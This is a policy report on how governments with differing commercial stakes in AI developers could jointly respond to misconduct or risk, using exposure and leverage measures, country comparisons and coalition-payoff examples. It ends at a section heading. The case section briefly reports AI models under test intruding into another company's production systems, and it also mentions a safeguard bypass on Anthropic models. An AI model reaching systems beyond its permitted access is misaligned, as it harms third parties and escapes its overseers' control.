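# How states with unequal commercial ties to AI developers can respond jointly to misconduct or risk

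## The states, the developers and what a joint response is

A few companies train the general-purpose AI models used across most of the world. The best known include the American firms OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and the Chinese firms Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. When one of these developers causes harm, or runs a serious risk of causing it, governments in many countries may want to act at the same time, but some have more to lose than others. One government collects taxes from the developer, another owns shares in it through a state fund, and a third has built public services on its model. Research on sanctions, regulation and international politics is relevant to how these governments can act together, but few people have yet studied the question for AI.

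### Joint and parallel responses

A joint response is a set of measures that several states agree to take together against a developer. The measures can differ, so one state may impose a fine while another stops buying the product, as long as they have agreed on the plan. In a parallel response, several states act over the same conduct without agreeing on what to do or when. Governments responded this way to the sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok began producing in December 2025, a case that Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes. A developer facing a parallel response can deal with each government separately and change its product only where the law forces it to.

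A developer's home state is the one where it has its headquarters and whose law applies to it most directly. A host state is any other state where the developer sells, invests, employs people or runs data centres. Anthropic's home state is the United States. Britain and Canada are host states, since the company's share prospectus lists operations in both, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*.

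Governments may respond to misconduct, meaning a broken rule or a harm already done, or to risk, meaning a harm they fear. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar pair of terms from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A serious AI incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of human rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

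*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes one case close to misconduct and another close to risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had got into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Whatever its legal status, the intrusion had already happened. A month earlier the US government had restricted two Anthropic models, reportedly because someone had found a way around their safeguards that exposed an ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. In that case the government acted on what users might do next. To respond jointly, states have to agree on what happened in a case of misconduct but on a forecast in a case of risk, and a government with money at stake will probably find a forecast easier to dispute.

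### One model, many jurisdictions

Developers sell the same product nearly everywhere. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists about 200 countries and territories, but not China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic is stricter about who may buy. Under its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it has since September 2025 refused to sell to any organisation more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China, wherever that organisation operates.

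AI development is concentrated in far fewer countries than AI sales are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models released by American organisations in 2025, 30 by Chinese ones, 5 by South Korean ones, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The count uses a hand-picked dataset from the research group Epoch AI, so it shows the general pattern but is not exhaustive. Other measures show even greater concentration. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on an index by the Center for a New American Security, put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI (the most capable models) at about 90%, and place all fifty of the top-ranked models in those two countries. France and Canada have developers, Mistral and Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that both train models below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations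 that California's law uses to define a frontier model.

Most governments have to deal with models that foreign companies built abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a system can also cause harm far from where the developer trained it. A developer may also move to escape strict rules.

A state can sometimes extend its authority beyond its territory. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) gives the usual legal grounds: the conduct has effects inside the state, the actor has its nationality, the state is protecting its essential interests, or the actor wants access to its market. For a host state facing an AI developer, market access is usually the most practical ground, because the state can require the developer to follow its rules or stop selling there. But *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that domestic rules do not reach a foreign provider that does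 not sell into the jurisdiction. A host state's regulator also cannot normally decide what the developer offers to people in other countries.

The home state has much more legal power over a developer than a host state does. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it provided its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the episode as proof that a home state can withdraw a model within days and without regard to alliances. No host state could have brought about a worldwide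 shutdown with one letter.

### Four commercial ties

A state can have a commercial tie to a developer as its home country, investor, supplier or customer. Many states have more than one of these ties.

The home state has the broadest tie because it hosts the developer's head office and much of its workforce, and is often its largest market. Anthropic made nearly two-thirds of its 2025 sales of almost $4.6 billion in the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

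The United Arab Emirates invests in AI developers through MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the country's national security adviser. MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), so it would lose money if a penalty lowered the value of any of them. Singapore is in a similar position, with fewer holdings. Its sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led the $30 billion funding round that Anthropic closed in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026).

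Taiwan is a supplier to AI developers, though mostly an indirect one. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC sells to chip designers such as Nvidia, and the developers buy or rent the finished hardware.

South Korea is a heavy customer. In September 2025, South Korea, Australia and Singapore each used Claude more per person than the United States did, and nearly 80% of consumer use came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Yet most of the revenue was American, as the sales figure above shows. That figure also includes business customers, who pay by volume, so the two are not directly comparable, but a country with many users may still contribute less to the developer's revenue than its government supposes.

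### Sanctions and regulatory enforcement

Governments have two established ways of putting pressure on a foreign company, and a joint response could use either.

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on dealings with a named state, company or person, to change its behaviour or deny it resources. The government orders its own banks, exporters and citizens to freeze the target's assets, refuse its payments or stop deliveries. The target need not have a presence in the country, because the restrictions bind those who deal with it. The legal basis is a resolution of the UN Security Council or a national foreign-policy or emergency law, such as the US International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The executive normally decides first and courts review afterwards, so the threshold of proof is low. The US Treasury needs a "reason to believe" that a target meets the criteria,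 and British ministers need "reasonable grounds to suspect" it. European courts require a sufficiently solid factual basis. A government could also act against an AI company by restricting exports of processors, controlling access to cloud computing or screening investment. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists these tools alongside sanctions.

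Regulatory enforcement targets particular conduct by a company within the regulator's jurisdiction. Its legal basis is a statute that already imposes a duty on the company, such as the EU's AI Act. A regulator that suspects a breach demands documents, hears the company's side and makes a finding. It can then order a remedy or impose a fine, and the company can appeal to a court. The regulator has to prove the breach, which in a civil case in Britain or the United States generally means showing that it more likely than not occurred. A criminal prosecution requires much stronger proof.

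This makes sanctions the faster instrument and the easier one to use against a risk. The June order to Anthropic was an export control, which is similar to a sanction, and the Commerce Department likewise issued it under a general statute without published criteria. But acting this quickly leaves other governments with little evidence to examine when they are asked to join. Politics is also an obstacle, because governments mostly sanction adversaries, and many of the states that might want to act against an American developer are US allies.

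Enforcement produces a finding that other states can check, but it requires a law with a relevant duty, and few states have one. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered the uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so in practice authorities can enforce them only after harm occurs. If these findings are right, many governments could join an enforcement action over misconduct only under older laws, such as those on privacy or consumer protection, and would have little law to enforce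 over risk.

### The central difficulty

Commercial exposure is what a state would lose in trade, investment, supply or services if its relations with the developer or the developer's home state ended. Leverage is what the developer would lose if the state cut those relations. The central difficulty is that both come from the same ties, so the states that could hurt a developer most are often those that would lose most by doing so. Taiwan could cut off the industry's supply of chips, but this would do severe financial damage to its own largest company. The United States can shut a model down, but this harms an American firm and its American customers. A country that buys little and invests nothing can be strict at little risk to itself, but the developer has little reason to comply.

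A state's leverage over a developer and its exposure to that developer are only loosely matched, which helps anyone trying to build a coalition. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade gives a state political power where the dependence is unequal, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this idea to AI supply chains. A state that is a large customer but could switch to a rival model within weeks might have considerable leverage and modest exposure. A state that had built its hospitals' software on a single model would be in the opposite position, and might hold back from a joint response even if no one threatened it.

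Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, find this kind of restraint in most of the governments that matter. They write that Washington has no incentive to constrain its own industry through international agreements. The EU has softened its approach under industry pressure, out of concern for growth and fear of an American backlash. Britain's government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment, while other middle powers worry about losing access to the technology. The paper appeared in March 2026. Three months later, the order to Anthropic showed that a home state will act hard against its own developer when it sees a security reason. But the United States acted alone rather than agreeing measures with its allies, and at first it made no exception for them.

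There is little direct evidence on how states would manage a joint response to an AI developer, and the arrangements for one hardly exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Only seven had them for sharing risk information and holding joint exercises across borders. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from research on sanctions, export controls, data protection and aviation, none of which is an exact match. In data protection, companies rebuilt their systems to satisfy European privacy law and then used them worldwide, because running a second, weaker system made no economic sense. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's argument that AI is different, since a developer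 can sell one model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. They also report Iradukunda's reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which makes separate versions costly. How much a few strict states can achieve without the rest depends partly on which of them is right.

A group of states that wants to act has to complete several tasks, roughly in this order. It measures what each member stands to lose and what each could make the developer lose, and works out when joining is worthwhile for a member. It establishes the facts and uses whatever willingness to act an incident has created. It then chooses measures, reaches a decision and shares the cost. Members need to accept one another's tests and findings, withstand retaliation from the developer's home state, and keep the measures in force until there is good reason to lift them.

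## Measuring each state's exposure and leverage

A government considering a joint response needs separate estimates of its exposure and its leverage. Ordinary trade statistics contain neither, so officials must build them from tax records, company filings, procurement contracts and customs data. Governments can compare their estimates only if they all follow the same steps.

### Listing the ties

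The list begins with the revenue, jobs and tax that the developer brings to the state. Most host states gain few jobs. In September 2025 Anthropic planned to hire for just over 100 positions across Dublin, London and Zurich, according to Reuters. The company is much larger now, but even several times that number would be small for three cities of that size.

When measuring investment exposure, officials can easily identify a state fund's stake, but pension funds and households hold shares through many separate accounts. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic planned public share offers in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of Europe as well as the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Savers who buy these shares will lose money if a penalty lowers the price, which gives their governments a new reason to hesitate.

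For data centres, officials should record the planned capacity and the contract terms, which vary widely. Anthropic can end one agreement to rent computing power from SpaceX at 90 days' notice from 2027, whereas a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. A planned data centre may also depend on the home state's permission. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that future US export controls on chips could limit where the company and its partners build, IANS reported.

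Use of the developer's models in government, industry and defence is harder to trace. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that almost every state except the United States and China reaches frontier models through programming interfaces and cloud services, so a ministry may be using Claude inside a product bought from another company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a way to find such hidden ties. It extracts supply relationships from public sources and maps them as arrows between organisations. Officials can then see where many organisations depend on one supplier, whose failure would spread to all of them. Public sources contain little about military use, so a government can usually record its own but not its partners'.

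The last item is the state's wider trade with the home state, including goods unrelated to AI. *Artificial Intelligence* cites recent economic research on how a dominant state can combine threats across several trading relationships to win concessions. Brazil has faced such pressure. The Trump administration imposed 50% tariffs on it in response to the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, according to Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance*. Although the dispute did not concern AI, a Brazilian official estimating the cost of acting against an American developer would have to include possible losses on the country's other exports.

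### How fast a state could replace each tie

The size of a commercial tie is a poor guide to how much harm losing it would do. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* argues that a chip supplier's power depends on its market share, but also on how long customers need to approve another supplier, how much stock they hold and how quickly anyone can build new capacity. Even where an equivalent chip exists, customers may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers to use it. Much the same is true of replacing an AI model built into other software.

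A simple formula makes this easier to compare:

*cost of losing a tie = (yearly value × years until a replacement works) + one-off cost of switching*

Suppose a country's companies gain $500 million a year from an AI writing tool but could switch to a rival in two weeks for $10 million. Losing the tool would cost them about $29 million, including two weeks of lost gains. Suppose also that the country's hospitals gain $100 million a year from software built on the same developer's model, and that installing and approving a replacement would take eighteen months and $40 million. Losing the software would cost the hospitals $190 million, over six times the companies' loss, although their annual gain is only a fifth as large.

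Officials would have to guess many of these numbers. The formula also assumes that the replacement is as good as the original. If it is worse, the state loses the difference in value every year. For defence, money may be the wrong unit, and it would be more useful to record how many weeks a system could operate without the model.

Governments in allied countries can learn from one real interruption. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models, and foreign users lost the more widely used one for less than three weeks. Records of which services stopped and what their operators used instead would probably be better evidence than asking those operators what they would do. But the interruption was too short to show how much harm a permanent one would cause.

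A company that moves from Claude to ChatGPT no longer depends on Anthropic, but it still depends on an American developer whose services the US government could restrict. Each state therefore needs one estimate of its exposure to a break with the developer alone and another, usually much higher, for a break with the developer's home state.

### What the developer would lose

Sales are the obvious first measure. The United States supplied nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, leaving about $1.6 billion from all other countries combined. A country that accounted for a tenth of those foreign sales would have provided about $160 million, or 3.5% of Anthropic's revenue.

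Growth makes such a loss easier to bear. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, up from about $4.7 billion in the first. If the same country still provided 3.5% of revenue, it spent roughly $400 million that quarter, far less than the almost $7 billion increase in the company's quarterly revenue. Anthropic does not expect to keep growing at this rate, so a threat to close a market may be more effective in a few years than it is now.

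National sales figures are also hard to obtain. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to Reuters, so a country's records may list purchases of Claude as payments to Amazon. The prospectus contains nothing specific about Indian customers or operations, according to IANS, so India would have to find the figure itself. A few buyers may matter more than whole countries. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five unnamed customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cancel at any time. A state where one of the five is based could have far more leverage than Anthropic's total sales there suggest.

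A shareholding gives a state limited leverage. When a state fund sells its shares, the developer loses no cash, because the buyer pays the fund. At Anthropic, a fund also can't easily outvote the management, because the seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Refusing to provide new money is a stronger threat, although Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments in June 2026, and its largest backers include Amazon and Google. It may still need foreign investors for years, because it has signed computing and infrastructure contracts that could cost up to $807 billion. Several large funds might raise its costs by refusing together, but one fund probably could not.

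Supplying chips gives a state much more power, but that power is difficult to direct at one company. Anthropic trains its models on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can survive a dispute with any one of them. It has much less choice about where those chips are made, but stopping deliveries from Taiwan would hurt every developer, including those that had done nothing wrong. Buyers cannot quickly approve another supplier, but export restrictions encourage them to stockpile, find substitutes and build factories elsewhere, so the effect would weaken over several years.

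Electricity may become a source of leverage because data centres need power sooner than many grids can connect them. A state with spare capacity can set conditions before construction starts. Once the data centre is built, the developer cannot move it, but the state will not want to lose the jobs and tax revenue it brings. Supplying staff gives a state less leverage. The American AI industry relies heavily on Indian engineers, for instance, but the US government decides whether to give them visas.

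### Six states compared

A coalition needs to know each state's exposure and leverage separately. Subtracting leverage from exposure would be simpler, but a country with almost no ties to a developer and one with enormous ties in both directions could then both score zero. Only the second could make the measures succeed, and it would need a lot of help to take part.

The six states below have different kinds of ties to AI developers. Information on investments comes from Semafor and Bloomberg, figures on use and offices from Reuters, and legal provisions from Schwab and colleagues. Open entries mark values that officials would still have to find in national records or company accounts, not zeros.

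| State | Known exposure | Possible leverage | Binding provisions on general-purpose AI, July 2026 | Important open entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (2026) | New capital | 2, both in Dubai's financial centre | Value of the stakes; planned data centres |
| Singapore | GIC co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic (February 2026); more Claude use per person than in the US (September 2025) | New capital; paying customers | Some, in 3 instruments | GIC's part of the $30 billion; use in government |
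| South Korea | More Claude use per person than in the US (September 2025) | Memory chips; paying customers | 8 | Spending on Claude; use in industry |
| Japan | Anthropic chose Tokyo for its first Asian office (2025) and planned to offer shares to the Japanese public (2026) | Chip-making equipment; government purchasing | 0 | Spending on Claude; household and pension holdings |
| Taiwan | TSMC's sales to AI chip designers | Almost all leading AI chips | Some, in 2 statutes | TSMC sales that depend on each developer |
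| Brazil | Exports to the US, which faced a 50% tariff in 2025 | Large consumer market | 18, in 3 instruments | Developers' sales; use in government |

Information is also missing for all six states on the tax that developers pay, the capacity of planned data centres, military use and the total value of trade with the United States. The comparison is therefore too incomplete to rank the states, but some differences are clear. The Emirates' known tie mostly creates exposure, since MGX could do little to the developers by selling its shares. Taiwan has both great exposure and great leverage. Brazil has more binding rules than any other state in the table, but its greatest exposure may be in trade unrelated to AI. Japan has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, but its government can set conditions as a buyer.

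### Exposure to Chinese models

A state that depends less on American developers may depend more on Chinese ones. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run because their internal parameters are published. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

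The investigators examined three companies that chose Chinese models for their cost, performance, speed and flexibility. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere had built a model for its coding tool Cursor on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, highlights two of the report's figures. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and its data omit companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, so Chinese models' true share could be higher or lower.

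If even the US government cannot easily tell how many American companies use Chinese models, other governments will struggle too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) explains that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

Even critics of these models give differing estimates of how hard they are to replace. The chairs compare them with telecoms equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the chairs also write in their foreword that replacing the models can take months of work, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has told the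 committees it will explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk. A software company with skilled engineers would probably need months, while a hospital or a power company might well need years.

The type of exposure also differs. Unlike the United States, which switched off Claude, China cannot switch off a model that a foreign company has already downloaded. It could withhold later versions, and the chairs report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Some new licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a state has little leverage over a developer whose model its companies download for free, because the developer loses no sales when they stop.

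Commercial exposure also leaves out harm from people who are not customers. The chairs cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea could still have suffered the attack even if it had banned every bank from using DeepSeek.

The chairs want Congress to act against what they describe as a deliberate Chinese strategy, which is a reason to read their account of the security risks with caution. Uren finds this account vague, since any AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss, and thinks the greater danger is that American developers cannot compete on price. The report's twelve recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The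 report also proposes a national programme to build American open-weight models. Cheap Chinese models make it easier for other states to replace an American one, if they are willing to accept the new dependence.

### How much leverage do middle powers have?

In writing on AI, "middle powers" usually means the larger economies without a frontier developer. Several writers think these states could have considerable leverage if they acted together. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that they pool their chokepoints in the AI supply chain and use them to bargain for access to frontier models. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that they insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, and argues that developers would gain from a bigger market. Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggests pooling capabilities and public purchasing in industrial AI, where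 American companies are less established. Chatham House advises countries to look for one or two specialist strengths that could give them leverage, though it also thinks many would do best to align with either the United States or China.

These proposals are mainly about gaining access to AI or depending less on others for it. A joint response would use the same leverage to restrict a developer, which might reduce access. A government that joined a coalition to get better models could easily leave if the coalition proposed giving them up.

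Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that middle powers can influence frontier AI development at all. He argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that rules for a large market worked on foreign technology companies while few politicians were paying attention, but that AI is now too prominent for that. If a European rule became a real burden, an American developer could ask Washington for help, and European governments already fear retaliation. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal".

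Leicht also warns that members of a coalition would gain a lot by defecting. He is criticising a plan by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, which he says involves threats to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Several regulators imposing the same fine would risk far less, so a member would gain less by leaving. His argument is therefore stronger against an attempt to stop or redirect AI development than against a demand that a developer repair a product or pay for damage, though even a modest demand could provoke the developer's home state.

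The sceptics have some historical support. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, argues that middle powers lack the shared ideology needed to hold a deeper coalition together. Asialink favours an alliance, but notes that most US allies stayed silent when Brazil faced the 50% tariffs. Asialink takes this silence as a reason to build unity, but it is also evidence that there was little unity at the time.

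Leicht's alternatives would reduce states' exposure first. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview with Reed, Leicht goes further, proposing that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is less than the $807 billion that Anthropic's contracts alone could cost, so a group of rich countries could conceivably afford it, but the plan would not help them with an incident next year.

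### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues recorded what twenty middle powers had adopted by 30 July 2026, which allows a partial test of these arguments. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals, with 382 provisions on general-purpose AI. Of the 85 binding provisions, the EU had 26, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions had none of their own, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

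Few of the binding provisions apply to the company that built the model. Britain's 12 are in two laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on a model's developer. Brazil's are in criminal, judicial and electoral rules. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require developers to assess risks. According to the survey's summary, no binding rule outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed chapter counts an article of South Korea's AI law as such a rule. The EU and South Korean laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, while South Korea sets its threshold ten times higher and adds two further conditions. A developer could break a European rule with a model that the Korean rule does not cover.

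Many governments can examine a model but cannot act on the results. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can take enforcement action based on its findings. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow or require developers and users to assess themselves. Ten jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious incidents. Only three reporting provisions in the survey set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, and one of those applies only to Brazilian courts.

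Schwab and colleagues reply to Leicht that middle powers have already made the change he recommends, because most of their rules concern how people use AI rather than how developers build it. This weakens his complaint that they focus on the wrong problem. But it supports his view of their limits, since a government gets little leverage over a developer from its market without a law that lets it set conditions there. Their survey covers written rules rather than enforcement, leaves out defence, and uses categories taken partly from EU law, which favours the EU. Its twenty jurisdictions are not a representative sample.

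Some governments may have more influence over companies than their written laws suggest. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order. Japan's 2026 purchasing guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major update, although it applies only to those selling to the government. Several governments could adopt the same purchasing rules without new powers over foreign developers. They would probably agree more easily on what to buy than on what a developer in another country may build.

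## When a state gains by joining

Once a government has estimated its exposure and leverage, it can work out whether joining a joint response would leave it better off than staying out. The participation condition for measures against an AI developer fits on one line. A state joins if:

*(added chance of success × value of success) + side payment ≥ commercial cost + expected retaliation*

Success means the developer does what the coalition demands, such as withdrawing a dangerous feature or compensating victims. The value of success is what that outcome is worth to the state, in the same units as the costs. The added chance is how much the state's joining raises the probability of success. The state cannot count the whole probability as its gain from joining, because it would still benefit from a safer product if it left the work to others. Economists call this free riding, and it explains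 why a state may refuse to join measures it hopes will succeed.

A side payment is money, market access or another benefit partners offer a state to offset the cost of joining. Commercial cost is the part of a state's exposure that the chosen measures put at risk, so a fine will usually cost less than a ban. Expected retaliation is the damage the home state might do multiplied by the probability that it does so, so a 50% chance of tariffs costing 140 counts as 70.

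### Four host states

Suppose a developer earns 35% of its revenue in its home state and the rest in four host states, A, B, C and D. Each host state values success at 100. The home state takes no part and, for now, does not retaliate. The chance of success equals the participating states' share of the developer's revenue.

| Host state | Share of revenue | Gain from joining | Cost of joining | Gain minus cost |
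|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 20% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| D | 25% | 25 | 40 | −15 |

A, B and C join, which gives them a 40% chance of success. D stays out and still has an expected benefit of 40. Joining would raise that benefit to 65 but cost D 40, leaving it with 25.

D's participation would raise the chance of success to 65%, which is worth 25 to each of the other three states, or 75 in total. D needs only 15 to make up its shortfall, so any payment to D between 15 and 75 would leave all four better off.

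The three members can afford this, but each may still try to avoid paying. If they split the 15 equally, B pays 5, which is more than the 4 it gains from membership. B would then do better to leave, provided A and C covered its share and D stayed. The members could instead pay according to what each gains, for example 7 from A, 3.5 from B and 4.5 from C. Or D could agree to join only if all three paid, so that if B left, D would leave too.

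Suppose the home state threatens D with retaliation that has an expected cost of 70. D's total cost rises to 110 and its shortfall to 85. The other three would gain only 75 from D's participation, so they would not be willing to pay D enough to join. A much smaller threat, with an expected cost of 6, would make C, an existing member, leave unless the others compensated it.

The states could choose a milder measure, such as ending government purchases instead of banning the product. Suppose this cuts D's total cost, including retaliation, to 18, and cuts every state's contribution to the chance of success by a fifth. D now adds 20 percentage points and joins without payment. A, B and C add 8, 8 and 16 points, which still covers their costs even if those costs don't fall. With all four taking part, the chance of success is 52%, compared with 40% for the stricter measure without D.

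The stricter measure is sometimes the better choice. If the home state does not retaliate, paying D to join it gives a 65% chance. The case for the milder measure depends on whether it avoids most of the retaliation, and a home state might object to any measure against its developer.

The example also gives host states more leverage than they would have over Anthropic, whose sales are mostly American. Suppose the home state accounted for 65% of the developer's revenue and the four host states split the other 35% in the same proportions as before. If their costs of joining did not change, only A would join, and the chance of success would be about 5%. Each of the other three could still benefit the group by more than its own cost, but none would itself gain enough to join. In practice their costs might also fall, since they would do less business with the developer.

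### How governments have chosen sanctions partners

Records of economic sanctions offer some evidence on whether governments make this kind of calculation. Wei's *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions* (2023) models a leading state that must decide whether to act alone or find a partner. A partner raises the chance of success by making it harder for the target to replace lost trade. But the partner may want a compromise over the measures, or compensation such as aid or debt relief. The compromise or compensation needed grows as the two governments' policies diverge.

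Payments can give a state a reason to join a collective response. Before the UN Security Council voted in 1990 to set Iraq a deadline for leaving Kuwait, the United States offered other members debt forgiveness and encouraged Saudi Arabia to give the Soviet Union $1 billion. Exemptions can serve the same purpose. The first sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine spared Belgium's diamond imports and Italy's exports of luxury goods.

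Wei tested the model on 533 cases of threatened or imposed trade sanctions from 1962 to 2000. A state that acted alone has no partner to measure, so Wei assigned every leading state its best potential partner. One test used the government with the most similar UN voting record, and another used the one that would add the most market power over the target. Leading states formed coalitions less often when even the most similar government was far from them in policy, and more often when the strongest partner would add a lot of market power.

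Wei then examined which partners the leaders of 173 multilateral sanctions had chosen. Policy similarity predicted a state's membership in every version of the test. The market power a partner would add no longer predicted membership once Wei controlled for the partner's overall national power or for whether both states were democracies. If governments behaved the same way towards an AI developer, they would first approach governments that already agreed with them, and might leave out a supplier or large customer whose help they needed more.

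The comparison holds only in part. UN votes measure broad agreement with the American-led order and reveal little about a government's views on AI. Companies also find substitutes differently than countries do. A developer short of computing power might sell the capacity freed by lost customers to someone else, so a state's share of the developer's revenue would overstate that state's leverage.

Another state's firms may also profit from a measure by backfilling, which means taking the business that participating states give up. Suppose two equally efficient suppliers rent data-centre space to a developer and one withdraws under government orders. In the standard economic model of two competing suppliers, with demand falling in a straight line as the price rises, the remaining supplier earns 2.25 times its earlier profit. The more strictly one government enforces the withdrawal, the more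 the other gains by staying out. This problem is greatest for measures that cut off chips, capital or data centres, and smaller for fines, which give other states' firms no business to take.

### When every state is necessary

So far, each additional state has raised the chance of success a little. A developer might instead ignore small losses and give way only when they exceeded the cost of changing its product. Suppose the measures are certain to succeed if the participating states account for at least 60% of the developer's revenue, and certain to fail otherwise. The four host states together account for 65%. If even A or B stays out, the share falls to 55%, so all four states are necessary.

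A state no longer gains by free riding, because the measures fail if any state stays out. If all four join, each gains 100 before costs, and even D is 60 better off after them. But a state that joins while another stays out bears its costs and gains nothing. Each government therefore has to decide whether it trusts the other three to join.

The more a state risks by joining, the more confident it must be that the others will join. A risks 2 to gain 100, so it should join if it sees at least a 2% chance that all the others will. B needs a 6% chance, C 15% and D 40%. Suppose D thinks that each of the others is 70% likely to join and that they will decide independently. The chance that all three join is 34%, so D stays out. If D thinks each is 80% likely to join, the chance is 51% and D joins too.

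The four could remove much of the risk by agreeing that no measure takes effect until states that together account for 60% of revenue have signed. This would protect them from starting with too few members, but not from a member leaving later.

What governments know about the developer determines which version of the example is more realistic. The first version assumes that the developer's breaking point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100% of revenue, so a coalition that accounts for 40% of revenue has a 40% chance of reaching it. Better financial information could therefore turn a problem of free riding into one of trust. Governments might also learn that the breaking point lies above 65%, in which case the host states could not succeed without the home state.

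### Bargaining over the terms

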